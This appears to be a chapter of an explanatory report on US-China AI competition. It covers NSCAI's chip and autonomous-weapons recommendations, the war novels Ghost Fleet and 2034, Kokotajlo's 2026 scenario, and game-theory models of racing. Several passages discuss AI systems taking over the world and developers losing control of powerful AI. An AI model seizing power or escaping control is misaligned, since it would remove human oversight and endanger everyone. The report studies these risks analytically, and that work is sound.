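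In the technology protection section of NSCAI's *Blueprint for Action* (2021), the commissioners asked the United States, the Netherlands and Japan to adopt a policy of "presumptive denial", under which officials refuse export licences by default. It would cover EUV machines and their specialized components, as well as ArF immersion machines able to make chips at 16 nm and below. Restrictions at the time covered only EUV, as van Gerven pointed out in *US report recommends sinking more ASML exports to China*, so including the immersion machines would extend them. The commissioners expected the policy to keep China from developing its own cutting-edge factories, and to damage its production of somewhat older chips by making repairs harder. If this did not work, the government could consider restricting other equipment, such as etching tools made by Japanese and British firms.

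The commissioners chose to restrict chipmaking machines because they thought other controls would fail or backfire. They considered AI algorithms too widely available to control, and thought sweeping limits on general-use chips would do substantial damage to American chip companies and might make the United States less competitive overall. For high-end AI chips, they proposed only that sellers report sales to China and certify that buyers would not use the chips for abuses such as mass surveillance. They thought certification would stop American firms from knowingly helping with such abuses but would not stop a determined buyer. Policy after 2021 was stricter than they had proposed on AI chips but looser on immersion lithography machines, which Chinese chipmakers were still acquiring when the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) appeared.

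### Not like the race to the moon

In the first paragraph of their summary, the commissioners wrote that the "race for AI supremacy is not like the space race to the moon." They thought AI was not even comparable to electricity, Lee's favourite analogy, but described it with Thomas Edison's phrase about electricity, "a field of fields". They saw no single breakthrough that would settle the race. Yet they called the second half of the report "Winning the Technology Competition" and wrote of winning "the AI era". Without such a breakthrough, winning can only mean staying ahead for as long as the competition lasts. The chip goal fits this meaning, since it sets a required lead but no end date.

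Neither the executive summary nor the summaries of the 16 chapters mention AGI. The commissioners come closest to describing a decisive strategic advantage when they write that advances in AI "build on themselves and confer significant first-mover advantages". They use this point to argue for investing early and do not predict that one country will come to dominate the world.

The commissioners also wanted to keep most ties with China. American and Chinese researchers and companies were deeply connected, often to the benefit of both sides, and cutting those ties would hurt Americans. The commissioners recommended "targeted disentanglement" in key sectors, which meant separating the two countries only where trade or research threatened security. NSCAI's *Technology Protection* added that 85 to 90 percent of the Chinese students who earned doctorates at American universities stayed in the country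 afterwards, so sending them away would hurt the United States. The commissioners did want stricter checks on researchers with links to foreign military institutions. Schmidt again supported limited separation in a foreword to the Carnegie Endowment's *U.S.-China Technological "Decoupling"* (2022), which argued that Washington was more likely to cut too many ties than too few.

NSCAI's *Blueprint for Action* (2021) proposed two separate sets of talks with China. In a dialogue on science and technology, the two countries would look for joint projects on climate change, public health and natural disasters, and raise complaints about data, standards and intellectual property. A strategic security dialogue would cover military AI and the danger of a crisis escalating by accident. The commissioners kept the two apart so that political quarrels would not interrupt the security talks. China had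 resisted a security dialogue for nearly ten years, but the commissioners saw signs of new interest because Chinese experts had joined several unofficial meetings on the safety of military AI.

### Testing and autonomous weapons

The commissioners argued that testing AI systems and making them reliable would help the American government move faster. If the systems fail or behave unpredictably, they wrote, leaders will not adopt them, operators will not use them and Congress will not fund them. They therefore asked for more research on reliability, better testing at the Defense Department and a senior official for responsible AI in each agency that needed one. Many writers on AI races, by contrast, assume a trade-off between safety and speed, in which a developer can go faster by taking fewer precautions.

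The commissioners were less optimistic about other countries. NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* predicts that competition could push states to field untested systems quickly, and to prefer designs that react so fast that people have little time to intervene. The commissioners expected Russia and China to give in to this pressure and the United States to resist it because of its procedures. Since 2012, for instance, senior Pentagon leaders had had to approve a lethal autonomous weapon before development and again before use. The commissioners admitted that the equivalent Russian and Chinese procedures were secret, "if they exist at all", so part of their evidence against the two countries was the lack of published rules. The American rules do support the commissioners' view of the United States, but nobody had yet tested them in a close race.

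In the same chapter, the Commission opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person directing each step. This was its most disputed conclusion. The commissioners thought such weapons could comply with the laws of war if a human authorized their use and the designers had tested them properly. Once a commander had approved an attack on a target or group of targets, the machine could complete it. A weapon operating for a long time in a city might need fresh approval more often than one under water. The commissioners also cited a study which found that mistaken targets caused about half of the incidents in which American forces killed or injured civilians in Afghanistan, an error that better recognition software might reduce.

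They gave several reasons against a treaty. Countries had discussed these weapons at the United Nations since 2014 without agreeing on a definition. To check compliance, inspectors would need to read the code inside other countries' weapons, which no military would allow. Russia and China would probably sign without intending to comply, so the treaty would mostly bind countries that obey international law. The Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* contrasted this position with that of human rights and arms control groups, which doubt that fully autonomous weapons can be trusted to follow the laws of war.

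The commissioners' proposal on nuclear weapons seems to weaken their case against a treaty on autonomous weapons. They wanted the United States to declare that only humans may authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and to press Russia and China to say the same. They conceded that no one could verify these promises, but thought them useful anyway, because each side has less reason to build a risky automatic launch system if it believes the others are not building one. Similar reasoning could support at least some limits on autonomous weapons. The difference seems to be that the United States wanted autonomous weapons but did not want to automate nuclear launches.

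Still, the commission saw some hope for arms control. It suggested an agreement on autonomous systems modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which set rules for American and Soviet ships that met at sea. It also suggested "automated escalation tripwires", built-in limits that would stop machines from escalating a conflict without human approval. It wanted the government to fund research on verification, for example on weapons that keep tamper-proof records for inspectors to sample. It was willing to consider sharing safety technology with Russia and China, as the United States had shared locks against unauthorized nuclear use with the Soviet Union in the 1970s. On a panel that week, Paul Scharre of CNAS (2021) singled out the report's chapter on weapons for discussion.

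### The objections

Some outside groups thought the Commission's idea of security was too narrow. A comment published by the Future of Life Institute (2020), a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, praised its papers on the pandemic but urged it to give infectious disease and other unconventional threats a proper place in the final report. In that report, the commissioners wrote that COVID-19 and climate change showed the need for a broader conception of national security, and asked for biosecurity to become a top-tier priority, but most of the recommendations are about rival states.

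Critics also objected to the commissioners' ties to industry. The commissioners recommended that the government buy more cloud computing and AI, and companies whose executives sat on the Commission stood to gain. Schmidt had left Alphabet's board in 2019 but still owned a lot of its stock. Defenders replied that most of the expertise was in industry, and that Congress and the administration had nominated the members knowing where they worked. In *Letter from the Executive Director*, Bajraktari wrote that the staff had consulted hundreds of people from companies, universities, civil society and government, and that nearly all of their partners were convinced AI needed more investment, which is not very surprising among people who work on AI. The commissioners also recommended limits on business, including controls on chipmaking equipment, but the firms that would lose most from those controls,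 such as ASML and Applied Materials, had no executive on the Commission.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group in Washington, sued the Commission over its secrecy in 2019, seeking its records and access to its meetings. A federal judge ruled that December that the freedom of information law applied to the Commission, and in June 2020 that the law requiring advisory committees to meet in public did too. In their preface, the commissioners list transparency as one of their two guiding principles. They count five public sessions totaling about 15 hours, more than 2,500 pages released under freedom of information requests, and more than 700 pages of drafts posted for comment. This was fairly open for a body that handled classified material, but the court had required much of it.

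Civil liberties groups worried more broadly that a commission meant to help security agencies adopt AI would treat privacy as secondary. The commissioners answered with a chapter on privacy and civil rights, arguing that the United States had to offer a democratic alternative to Chinese surveillance. They asked for more public transparency, auditing tools, a way for people harmed by government systems to seek redress, and a task force to study new concerns. These measures would help people find out about abuses and complain about them, but the executive summary does not name any kind of domestic surveillance that American agencies should give up.

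## Near-future war novels and early AI scenarios

On 9 March 2021, eight days after the Commission submitted its report, Penguin Press published *2034: A Novel of the Next World War*, by Elliot Ackerman, a novelist and journalist who had served as a Marine, and James Stavridis, a retired admiral who had commanded NATO's forces in Europe. In the novel, China sinks an American fleet and the two countries destroy several of each other's cities, but AI hardly matters in the war. That August, Daniel Kokotajlo, then at a research group called the Center on Long-Term Risk, posted a year-by-year story of how AI might develop up to 2026, which contains no war. Later AGI scenarios combined AI development with war between the United States and China.

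### Ghost Fleet

Ackerman and Stavridis may have borrowed their subtitle from *Ghost Fleet: A Novel of the Next World War* (2015). P. W. Singer, a political scientist who studies modern warfare, and August Cole wrote *Ghost Fleet* to explore how new technology might affect a future war, and supported the story with more than 400 endnotes. In the novel, popular unrest has brought down the Chinese Communist Party, and a group of businessmen and military officers called the Directorate rules China. The Directorate attacks the United States with Russian help and occupies Hawaii.

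China prepares the attack by planting a virus in the Defense Intelligence Agency's computers and infected microchips in American F-35 fighters. It shoots down satellites, so the Americans lose GPS and much of their communications. It has also found a way to track nuclear-powered submarines. The United States recovers by bringing old warships out of reserve, the "ghost fleet" of the title, because they don't depend on the equipment China has compromised. The war ends with the borders roughly where they started. Singer and Cole also include railguns and drone swarms.

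Stavridis called *Ghost Fleet* "a startling blueprint for the wars of the future", and *2034*, the novel he later wrote with Ackerman, has a similar plot. In both, China surprises an overconfident America with a technology nobody in Washington knew about, and the Americans fight back with older equipment. The main difference is that the war in *2034* becomes nuclear.

### How the war in 2034 escalates

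In the novel *2034*, Commodore Sarah Hunt is leading three American destroyers through the South China Sea on 12 March 2034. They are on a freedom-of-navigation patrol, meant to show that the United States rejects China's claim to the waters. Hunt finds an unflagged trawler with smoke pouring from its bridge and believes she is helping a ship in distress. When her crew find sensitive communications equipment on board, she seizes the boat. The Chinese have put the trawler there as bait, and Hunt's decision to keep it gives Beijing a grievance. American University's *Book Review of 2034*, by the graduate student Kathryn Urban, quotes the novel's name for this, a "Chinese finger trap".

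On the same day, Major Chris "Wedge" Mitchell, a Marine pilot, is testing new stealth equipment over the Strait of Hormuz when his F-35 stops responding to his controls. Iran, using Chinese technology, flies the plane to an Iranian airfield and takes him prisoner. Officials in Washington think the two crises are unrelated until Lin Bao, the Chinese defence attaché, telephones Sandy Chowdhury of the White House national security staff. Lin Bao offers to trade the aircraft and pilot for the trawler, but the two sides fail to agree.

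China then shuts down the White House's computer systems and cuts the power on the East Coast. At sea, a Chinese jamming system controls every computer within a certain radius, so Hunt cannot talk to the rest of her flotilla. According to Nelson's book review in the US Air Force's *Journal of Indo-Pacific Affairs*, the Chinese sink two of the destroyers and let the third limp back to Japan with the news. The Chinese plan has worked so far, and things might have stopped there.

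American leaders still underestimate the jamming technology, so they send the Seventh Fleet into the same waters with ships and aircraft that are just as vulnerable to it. The Chinese sink 37 of its 40 vessels, including two aircraft carriers. The Strategist's *From the bookshelf* (2021), a review from an Australian think tank, says the predictable American move and the excessive Chinese response both made things worse. China also uses false satellite data and "cyber cloaking" to hide its forces while it takes Taiwan.

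The Russians, seeing a chance to cause trouble, now cut undersea internet cables. The eastern seaboard goes offline, the Midwest loses 80 percent of its connections, the power fails across the country and the markets panic. According to *2034*, Chan's (2021) review for LSE IDEAS, a foreign policy centre at the London School of Economics, the Americans mistake the sabotage for a Chinese attack. They cannot retaliate in kind, since in the novel the United States has no comparable cyber weapon, and it has already lost most of a fleet. The president is an independent, and a hashtag campaign to free Wedge has pushed her toward a harder line. Afraid of looking weak, she orders a nuclear strike on the port of Zhanjiang, which kills about 10 million people.

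The Chinese did not know where America's red lines were and had not expected it to use nuclear weapons. They destroy San Diego and Galveston, hoping to deter the United States from closing in on Taiwan. The Americans respond by ordering strikes on three Chinese cities. Each government now expects its next strike to make the other stop, though the last one led to retaliation.

India finally intervenes. Chowdhury's uncle is an admiral in the Indian navy, which gives the White House an unofficial channel, and India has the same kind of cyber and stealth technology as China. It sinks China's flagship carrier, the *Zheng He*, and demands that both sides stop. The Americans try to recall their bombers, but Wedge, back in combat and flying without the usual electronic aids, reaches Shanghai and dies delivering his bomb, which kills another 30 million people. The war then ends, leaving India as the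 strongest power.

### Cyber weapons and hardly any AI

AI plays no part in any of these turning points. Nelson and the three other reviewers in American military journals describe jamming, hacking, hijacked controls and cut cables, but none mentions an AI system. At a Carnegie Council event (2021) soon after publication, Stavridis mentioned AI once, at the end of a list of fields in which the United States should "up [its] game". AI becomes a subject only in the sequel, *2054* (2024).

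People make every decision to escalate in the book, for reasons such as pride, bad information and fear of appearing weak, so the Commission's "escalation tripwires" for machines would not have helped. The novel is also a case against the Commission's plan to link the military's sensors and weapons and give up equipment that did not fit. In *2034* the Chinese attack such connections, and American pilots get through only because someone has kept simpler aircraft. One character complains about the US military's "cult of technology". Ackerman told the Carnegie Council that he and Stavridis wanted that theme in the book, although he did not want readers to take any character's opinion as his or Stavridis's own.

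### A warning with an adjustable date

Stavridis told the Carnegie Council that *2034* was "not predictive—at least, I hope it's not predictive" but cautionary. He compared the danger to 1914, when European governments stumbled into war despite heavy trade and related royal families, and he repeated the comparison to Gardels in *War With China Over Taiwan Is Not A Fictional Worry*. His models were Cold War works, including *Dr. Strangelove*, *Fail-Safe* and John Hackett's *The Third World War: August 1985*. He believes such stories helped prevent a nuclear war by helping people imagine one, and he wants the same for cyber weapons, starting with talks between the United States, China and Russia. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) quoted Ackerman on why stories about cyber warfare are needed: "we don't see it", so it is easy to assume that the next war will resemble the last.

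The date in the title is less of a forecast than it looks. Ackerman said that he and Stavridis first considered the late 2050s, moved the war closer as they wrote, and settled on the year and the title quite late. Stavridis did tell the same audience that the trend lines toward war with China in 10 to 15 years were inarguable. But his evidence came from the testimony of Admiral Philip Davidson, the American commander in the Pacific, that China might move against Taiwan within six years, and not from the novel.

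### What military and academic readers made of it

Several former senior officials took the warning in *2034* seriously. Elliot Ackerman's website carries endorsements of the novel from two former defence secretaries, James Mattis and Robert Gates, and Mattis called its series of miscalculations realistic. Martin Petersen, who once ran the CIA's office for East Asian analysis, gave the book four out of four "trench coats" for its clear warning.

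The most common objection to the novel *2034* is that China's superiority in cyber weapons is too complete. Woodson's *Book Review* in the *Journal of Indo-Pacific Affairs* calls it "cyber magic" that appears whenever the plot needs it. Urban doubts that Chinese hackers could move smoothly through American military networks without an American response, and says China's real strengths seem to be stealing intellectual property and influencing public opinion. Conaway's *Book Review* in the same journal criticises the novel for explaining almost nothing about how the technology works. Even Nagl, a retired officer who admired the book, thought American defences were unlikely to be this vulnerable, in a review also titled *2034*.

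Events of the time gave the plot some support. The SolarWinds hack, allegedly Russian and discovered shortly before the novel came out, reached the Treasury and Commerce departments and probably parts of the Pentagon. Nagl thought the May 2021 attack on the Colonial pipeline, which interrupted fuel supplies in the eastern United States, made the plot more believable. But breaking into an office network is very different from controlling every computer on a warship, and neither attack showed that one country could do this to another without suffering the same. Stavridis told the Carnegie Council that the United States could not defend its networks because they have too many points of entry. If that is right, China's networks should be open to attack too. The novel assumes, less plausibly, that China and India have found a weapon the United States has missed.

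Woodson's other objections are about nuclear strategy. He thinks any American government since the 1960s would have treated an attack that cut it off from its nuclear forces as the start of a nuclear war and responded massively, so the story should have ended within days. He also points out that governments have often lost sensitive equipment to a rival without going to war, as when Soviet pilots defected with advanced aircraft. And if China had already cut American communications, nobody in Washington could have ordered Hunt to return the trawler.

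Conaway thinks the least realistic part is that the nuclear exchange stops. He finds it almost impossible to believe that China would lose Shanghai and not destroy the remaining big American cities. Woodson also dislikes India's role, because it means the book never has to explain how the United States and China could have stopped by themselves. The Strategist's reviewer noticed that nobody uses the hotline between the two capitals and that China's president, who would normally chair the body that commands its armed forces, never appears. The president's absence matters a lot in a book about how governments misread each other.

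Urban also judged *2034* against three weaknesses that the historian Lawrence Freedman found in such fiction when he studied old predictions of war for *The Future of War* (2017). Writers want the good side to win, they prefer a knockout blow to the long struggles that wars usually become, and they choose sweeping thriller plots over close analysis. Urban thought *2034* avoided the first two, since America helps to cause a catastrophe and the conflict builds in stages. Her judgment on the knockout blow seems generous, given that China destroys nearly a whole fleet in one battle. She thought the book had the third weakness and was unlikely to be of real value to decision-makers.

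### Fiction in military teaching

Armed forces encouraged this kind of reading. American military leaders recommended *Ghost Fleet* to their troops, and the US Army's training command made Singer one of its "mad scientists". He later founded a company called Useful Fiction. Urban quotes his argument that people are more likely to read "an engrossing story than a white paper". In *Joint Force Quarterly*, a journal for American officers, Nagl wrote that every officer should read *2034* and that it would suit the discussion sessions units hold for officers' professional development.

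A recommendation does not show that officers read the book or learned from it. The closest evidence that it was taught comes from Nikolas Gvosdev, who teaches at the US Naval War College and hosted the Carnegie Council event. He said that students at the college end their national security course by describing a possible future, either one that America must prepare for or one that it can still avoid. He compared *2034* to this work but did not say that the college assigned it.

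In *Reviewing 2034*, Petersen uses historical examples to argue for taking such books seriously. In 1925 the British writer Hector Bywater published *The Great Pacific War*, in which Japan launches a surprise attack on the United States at the Panama Canal Zone. In a 1932 war game, Admiral Harry Yarnell showed how Japan could surprise Pearl Harbor, but his superiors dismissed the result. Both are good examples of people imagining what officials did not yet take seriously, but they are remembered because Japan did attack. The war Hackett set in August 1985 did not happen, and nobody can tell from that whether his scenario was unlikely or his warning worked.

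A novel can show how one event might lead to another, and it can raise questions that planners have missed. The cable episode is the best example in *2034* because nothing in it is far-fetched. Even an officer who doesn't believe the rest of the plot can consider how quickly the American government would know who was responsible if Russia cut cables during a crisis with China, and what it would do in the meantime.

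A novel gives almost no information about how likely a war is, and the details that make its story convincing also make that exact story less likely to happen. The plot of *2034* depends on at least eight events, including a deliberate Chinese provocation, a jamming weapon that works perfectly, a Russian attack blamed on China and an Indian intervention that succeeds. Even if each had a 70 percent chance once the earlier ones had happened, the whole sequence would have a chance of about 6 percent. War could still be likely, because it could start in many other ways. Estimating its overall likelihood requires evidence that covers all of them, such as how often similar crises have ended in fighting.

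In September 2017 Prabowo Subianto, then leader of Indonesia's opposition and later its president, told a party meeting that Indonesia might break up by 2030. He was citing a background detail in the novel *Ghost Fleet*, which he treated as an academic study.

### What 2026 Looks Like

In *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo (2021) tried to write the most realistic account of the future he could, something the novelists said they were not trying to do. He wrote it for a workshop on "vignettes", short concrete stories about the future, and published it on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk. He wrote a history of 2022, assumed it had happened, worked out what would most plausibly follow in 2023, and repeated this for each year. He thought most stories are written backwards from an ending the author has already chosen. Stavridis described almost exactly that approach when he told the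 Carnegie Council that one should put a war 10 to 15 years ahead and "reverse-engineer it back to the present".

In Kokotajlo's story, chatbots become popular by 2023 and their makers spend hundreds of millions of dollars to train the largest models. Progress then comes less from making models bigger than from letting them work for longer in what he calls "bureaucracies", where copies of a model divide up a task and pass notes to themselves. By 2026 these have become useful assistants. He names no Chinese company among the builders of the giant models of 2022, only OpenAI, Google, Facebook and DeepMind.

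China comes up in Kokotajlo's scenario mainly in connection with chips. By 2024 the US and China are in "a full-on chip battle", with export controls and tariffs. This barely slows overall hardware progress, because by then AI helps to design chips, so newcomers need less time and human talent. Kokotajlo does not say which country gains. He also expects a worldwide chip shortage to ease in 2024 as new factories open, and to return in 2026 when demand jumps.

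The rest of what Kokotajlo says about China concerns propaganda. In his scenario, the Chinese government uses AI to persuade and censor more enthusiastically than Western governments do. It is pleased with the results in Xinjiang and Hong Kong, and privately brings forward the date when it thinks it can safely annex Taiwan. The scenario mentions Taiwan in only that one sentence, which suggests control through opinion as much as through invasion. By 2026 the internet has split into four territories with separate rules and chatbots, run by the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Putin. Kokotajlo thinks the chatbots outside the Western left's territory are generally less advanced. No states go to war with each other, and the closest the scenario comes to war is Kokotajlo's remark that people find it a miracle that America has not had a civil war. Washington and Beijing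 are not racing to build AGI either.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* later claimed that Kokotajlo got everything right except the date of US restrictions on chip exports to China, which came in late 2022 rather than 2024, and the flood of AI propaganda, which did not arrive. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, an interview with him for the magazine *Asterisk*, Collier (2026) found the piece "frighteningly accurate" on the technology. But she pointed out that chip factories took longer to build than he had expected and that the chip shortage got worse, and he agreed that he had probably overestimated the factories. His predictions were much better on software than on chips and politics, the two subjects where his story deals with China, so his good record on chatbots is weak evidence about what the two governments will do.

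Kokotajlo told Collier that a fully detailed story is far less likely to be true than a few specific claims, and that he sees scenarios as an addition to ordinary forecasting, where people put probabilities on single events. Writing out the steps can show that a future one had dismissed is coherent, or that a future one had believed in has gaps. It also raises new questions. Kokotajlo started to think about what chatbots would learn to say about their own feelings only because his story had reached a year when millions of people were asking them.

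He stopped *What 2026 looks like* at 2026 because he found the next chapter, in which AI systems take over the world in 2027, hard to write. He posted the earlier years without it. In a note added after ChatGPT came out, he described the unfinished chapter and said that when he wrote the story he thought there was about an even chance of AGI by 2029. The ending he had planned was a defeat for people everywhere. The contest between the United States and China became central to his forecasts only in *AI 2027*, which he and several co-authors published in April 2025.

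## Models and research agendas on the danger of racing

Researchers at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute had long worried about the ending Kokotajlo planned, in which AI systems take over and neither country wins. Nick Bostrom, the institute's director, and several colleagues thought that people who built a very powerful AI in a hurry might lose control of it, and that competition would make them hurry. If they were right, a race is dangerous whoever wins it, because a careless winner puts everyone at risk, including itself. Most of this literature is about "teams" or "companies", and some of it never mentions China.

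### How a lead could become decisive

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom asked what would happen if one project beat its rivals to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at all important tasks. He thought the project might gain a decisive strategic advantage, which he defined as technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Neither Lee nor the Commission meant anything so extreme by winning the race.

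The argument depends on how fast AI improves. If one project is six months ahead of another and both projects' systems double in ability every year, the leader's system is about 1.4 times as capable as its rival's. If they double every month, the same six-month lead makes the leader's system 64 times as capable. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) cite Bostrom for the similar point that gaps between developers tend to grow when progress is extremely rapid, and that the leader could use its advantage to undermine the others. They ask readers to imagine a company whose tools for cyber attack and defence were more than a decade ahead of everyone else's.

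Bostrom thought one project would probably gain a decisive advantage if AI went from roughly human ability to superintelligence in days or weeks, since a second project was unlikely to be at the same stage at the same time. If this took decades, rivals could catch up by copying, spying or hiring. At speeds in between, either outcome was possible. *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018), a research agenda from the same institute, lists ways in which progress could suddenly speed up. For example, AI systems might begin to improve themselves, or a new algorithm might make much better use of existing computers. Askell and colleagues said only that some researchers had hypothesized such a jump. The argument does not establish how long leads last in practice.

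The prospect of a decisive advantage gives rivals a reason to hurry even if none of them wants to dominate anyone. A government that expects the winner to have power over the loser will accept risks it would otherwise refuse, even if it only suspects that a rival is close. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) uses the atomic bomb as an example. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and privately urged the US government to delay for more calculations and tests. His colleagues showed that this was improbable, but some of them stayed worried until after the first test. The government pressed on partly because it did not know how much progress Germany had made. Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail.

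### The Armstrong–Bostrom–Shulman model

Bostrom had already helped to develop a short mathematical model of the incentive to hurry. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) set out the model, and the journal *AI and Society* published the paper in 2016.

*n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to a maximum μ. Each team also chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete precautions. The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds its AI first, so each unit of precaution slows a team by one unit. The winning team's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

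A team values its own success at 1, another team's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. Here *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who builds the AI, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues left out higher values, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

μ determines how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. A team can gain at most one point by dropping all its precautions. If μ is 2, the most skilled team possible is two points ahead of the least skilled, so the weaker team can close half that gap by taking no precautions. If μ is close to 0, skill hardly matters, and the only stable outcome is for every team to take no precautions.

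Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. They did this for teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own, for teams that know only their own, and for teams that know everyone's.

| What teams know | Safety in equilibrium (at most 1) | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | μ/(*en*) | 1 − μ/(*en*), or 0 if μ is at least *en* |
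| Only their own capability, *x* | *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1) | 1 − *n*μ/[(*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)], or (*en* − *e* + 1)ⁿ/[(*n* + 1)μⁿ] if μ is at least *en* − *e* + 1 |
| Everyone's capability | Δ/*e* for the leading team, where Δ is its lead in capability over the next team | 1 − μ/[*e*(*n* + 1)], plus (μ − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/[*e*(*n* + 1)μⁿ] if μ is at least *e* |

If two teams race with *e* = 1 and μ = 2, and nobody knows any capabilities, both choose the same safety level. A team that slightly reduces its precautions becomes a little more likely to win, but it also makes a disaster more likely in the half of races it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when safety is 2/(1 × 2) = 1, so both teams take full precautions and the risk is zero. With five teams, each would have won only a fifth of the time, so a team that reduces its precautions endangers fewer of its own wins. Safety falls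 to 2/5, and the probability of disaster is 0.60.

If each of the two teams knows only its own capability, each chooses a safety level equal to half its capability in equilibrium. The more capable team always wins. The winner's capability averages 4/3, so its safety level averages 2/3 and the chance of disaster is one in three.

If both sides' capabilities are public, the precautions the leader can take increase with its lead, from almost none when it is barely ahead to complete precautions when it is a full point ahead. A leader that is 0.4 ahead can choose a safety level of exactly 0.4, because its rival would have to drop every precaution just to draw level, and would then be certain to cause a disaster. Averaged over all possible leads, the probability of disaster is 0.42.

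The formulas give these risks for several sets of values:

| Race | Capabilities unknown | Each team knows its own | All capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, μ = 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, μ = 2 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, μ = 2 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Two teams, *e* = 1, μ = 4 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |

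Halving the enmity between two teams nearly halves the risk when they know something about capabilities. Adding teams usually raises the risk. But it can lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, because only weak teams take chances and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others. For instance, with enmity *e* = 0.5 and the importance of skill μ = 4, the risk is about 5 percent with two teams and 4 percent with five.

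### Why more information can raise the risk

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams were safest when they knew least. A team that does not know how good it is must assume that it has an ordinary chance of winning, and so of causing the disaster. A team that learns it is weak has less to lose and will probably be beaten if it is careful, so it takes more risks. Strong teams take more care, but in the two-team example both teams were already fully careful before they learned their strength, so the strong team's caution cannot make up for the weak team's risk-taking.

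Public information adds another danger because a strong team may discover an equally strong one right behind it. When teams know only their own capabilities, the winner can be high-risk only if every team happens to be weak, which is rare, while a close second place is much more common. The difference grows as skill becomes more important. Doubling μ, the importance of skill, from 2 to 4 cuts the risk in the two-team race to a quarter of its earlier level when capabilities are private, but only to a little over half when they are public.

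The ranking of private and public information is less firm than the paper's summary suggests. In the last row of the table, where enmity and μ are both low, public information is safer than private. Complete ignorance is safest throughout the table, but it is hard to maintain. Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers in 2013 were close to it, because they knew their own resources but not how hard AI was or which approach would work. If that was right, every later result that showed which approach worked moved the field away from the safest case.

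Some practical advice followed from the model. Researchers could favour technical approaches in which cutting corners gains little. Teams could merge, share discoveries or agree on common aims, and governments could build trust between nations. Where public information makes a race more dangerous, teams might keep what they know secret, though secrecy makes trust harder to build.

### What the model takes for granted

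In the model, only the first to finish wins anything, and only the winner's precautions affect the result. The model fits a contest for a decisive strategic advantage, but it fits Lee's contest for markets badly, because the second company to arrive in Indonesia can still make money there. It also does not fit the Commission's open-ended goal of staying ahead in chips.

Every team in the model also knows exactly what its precautions cost and how much risk they remove, which real developers do not. The commissioners argued that careful testing would speed up the American government's use of AI. If it also speeds up the builders of powerful systems, they have much less reason to cut corners than the model assumes. Dafoe used the term "safety production function" for the relationship between the cost of precautions and the risk they remove, and asked researchers to find out what it looks like.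 On the easy view, developers can reliably prevent a catastrophe for perhaps 1 to 10 percent of the cost of building the system, and on the middle view for 10 to 100 percent. On the hard view, safety costs more than the system itself, and getting it right is like landing on the Moon without ever having made a test launch.

The teams in the model also do not talk to each other. They cannot make agreements, punish a rival who breaks one, or decide together to wait. They cannot drop out either, so some team always builds the AI. Armstrong and colleagues mention agreements as a way out of the equilibrium but do not model them. The model therefore shows that careful people can end up taking serious risks if they all act alone. It cannot be used to estimate how likely a disaster is, since nobody has measured *e* or μ for any real race.

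The model also names no countries, and its teams could be companies, universities or governments. Other writers applied it to the United States and China. For example, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites Armstrong and colleagues, presumes that these two countries would be the racers, and warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. In the model's terms, such officials have an enmity close to 1.

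### Companies that could cooperate

Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI, applied the argument to companies and added cooperation, which the model leaves out. They noted that drug companies also gain by reaching the market early, but do not compete by abandoning safety tests. They thought the most likely explanation was that regulation, lawsuits and customers make unsafe drugs expensive for the companies that sell them. These pressures are weaker for AI. Customers cannot easily judge how safe a complex system is, much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it, and regulators often lack the knowledge to set good rules.

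Askell and colleagues treated racing as a collective action problem, in which all companies would prefer that everyone be careful but each fears being careful alone. Whether a company cooperates depends on the payoffs and on *p*, the probability it assigns to its rival cooperating too. Suppose being careful together is worth 4 to a company, being careful alone is worth 0, exploiting a careful rival is worth 3, and being careless together is worth 2. The company should then be careful only if *p* is above two-thirds. If a new rule reduced the value of exploiting a careful rival from 3 to 2, a *p* just over one-half would be enough. If exploiting a careful rival were worth 5, no amount of trust would make it worth being careful. Askell and colleagues list five things that help companies cooperate: trust, a larger shared gain from caution, a smaller loss from being careful alone, a smaller gain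 from exploiting a careful rival, and a worse result when everyone is careless.

Askell and colleagues also doubted that AI has a finish line, and thought companies may be in a perpetual race to stay ahead. They noted that being first is often not an advantage, since later companies can learn from the leader's mistakes and copy its research. A perpetual race still rewards speed, especially when companies are close together. But because the same companies compete repeatedly, they can build trust and punish cheating, so Askell and colleagues thought that modeling the race as a one-off game made cooperation look harder than it was.

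They suggested that companies correct false beliefs about rivals' interests, work together on shared research problems, open more of their work to oversight, and reward those who meet safety standards. They cited OpenAI's 2018 promise to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. The promise addresses the close race that Armstrong and colleagues feared, but OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival met that description.

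### Races that luck can decide

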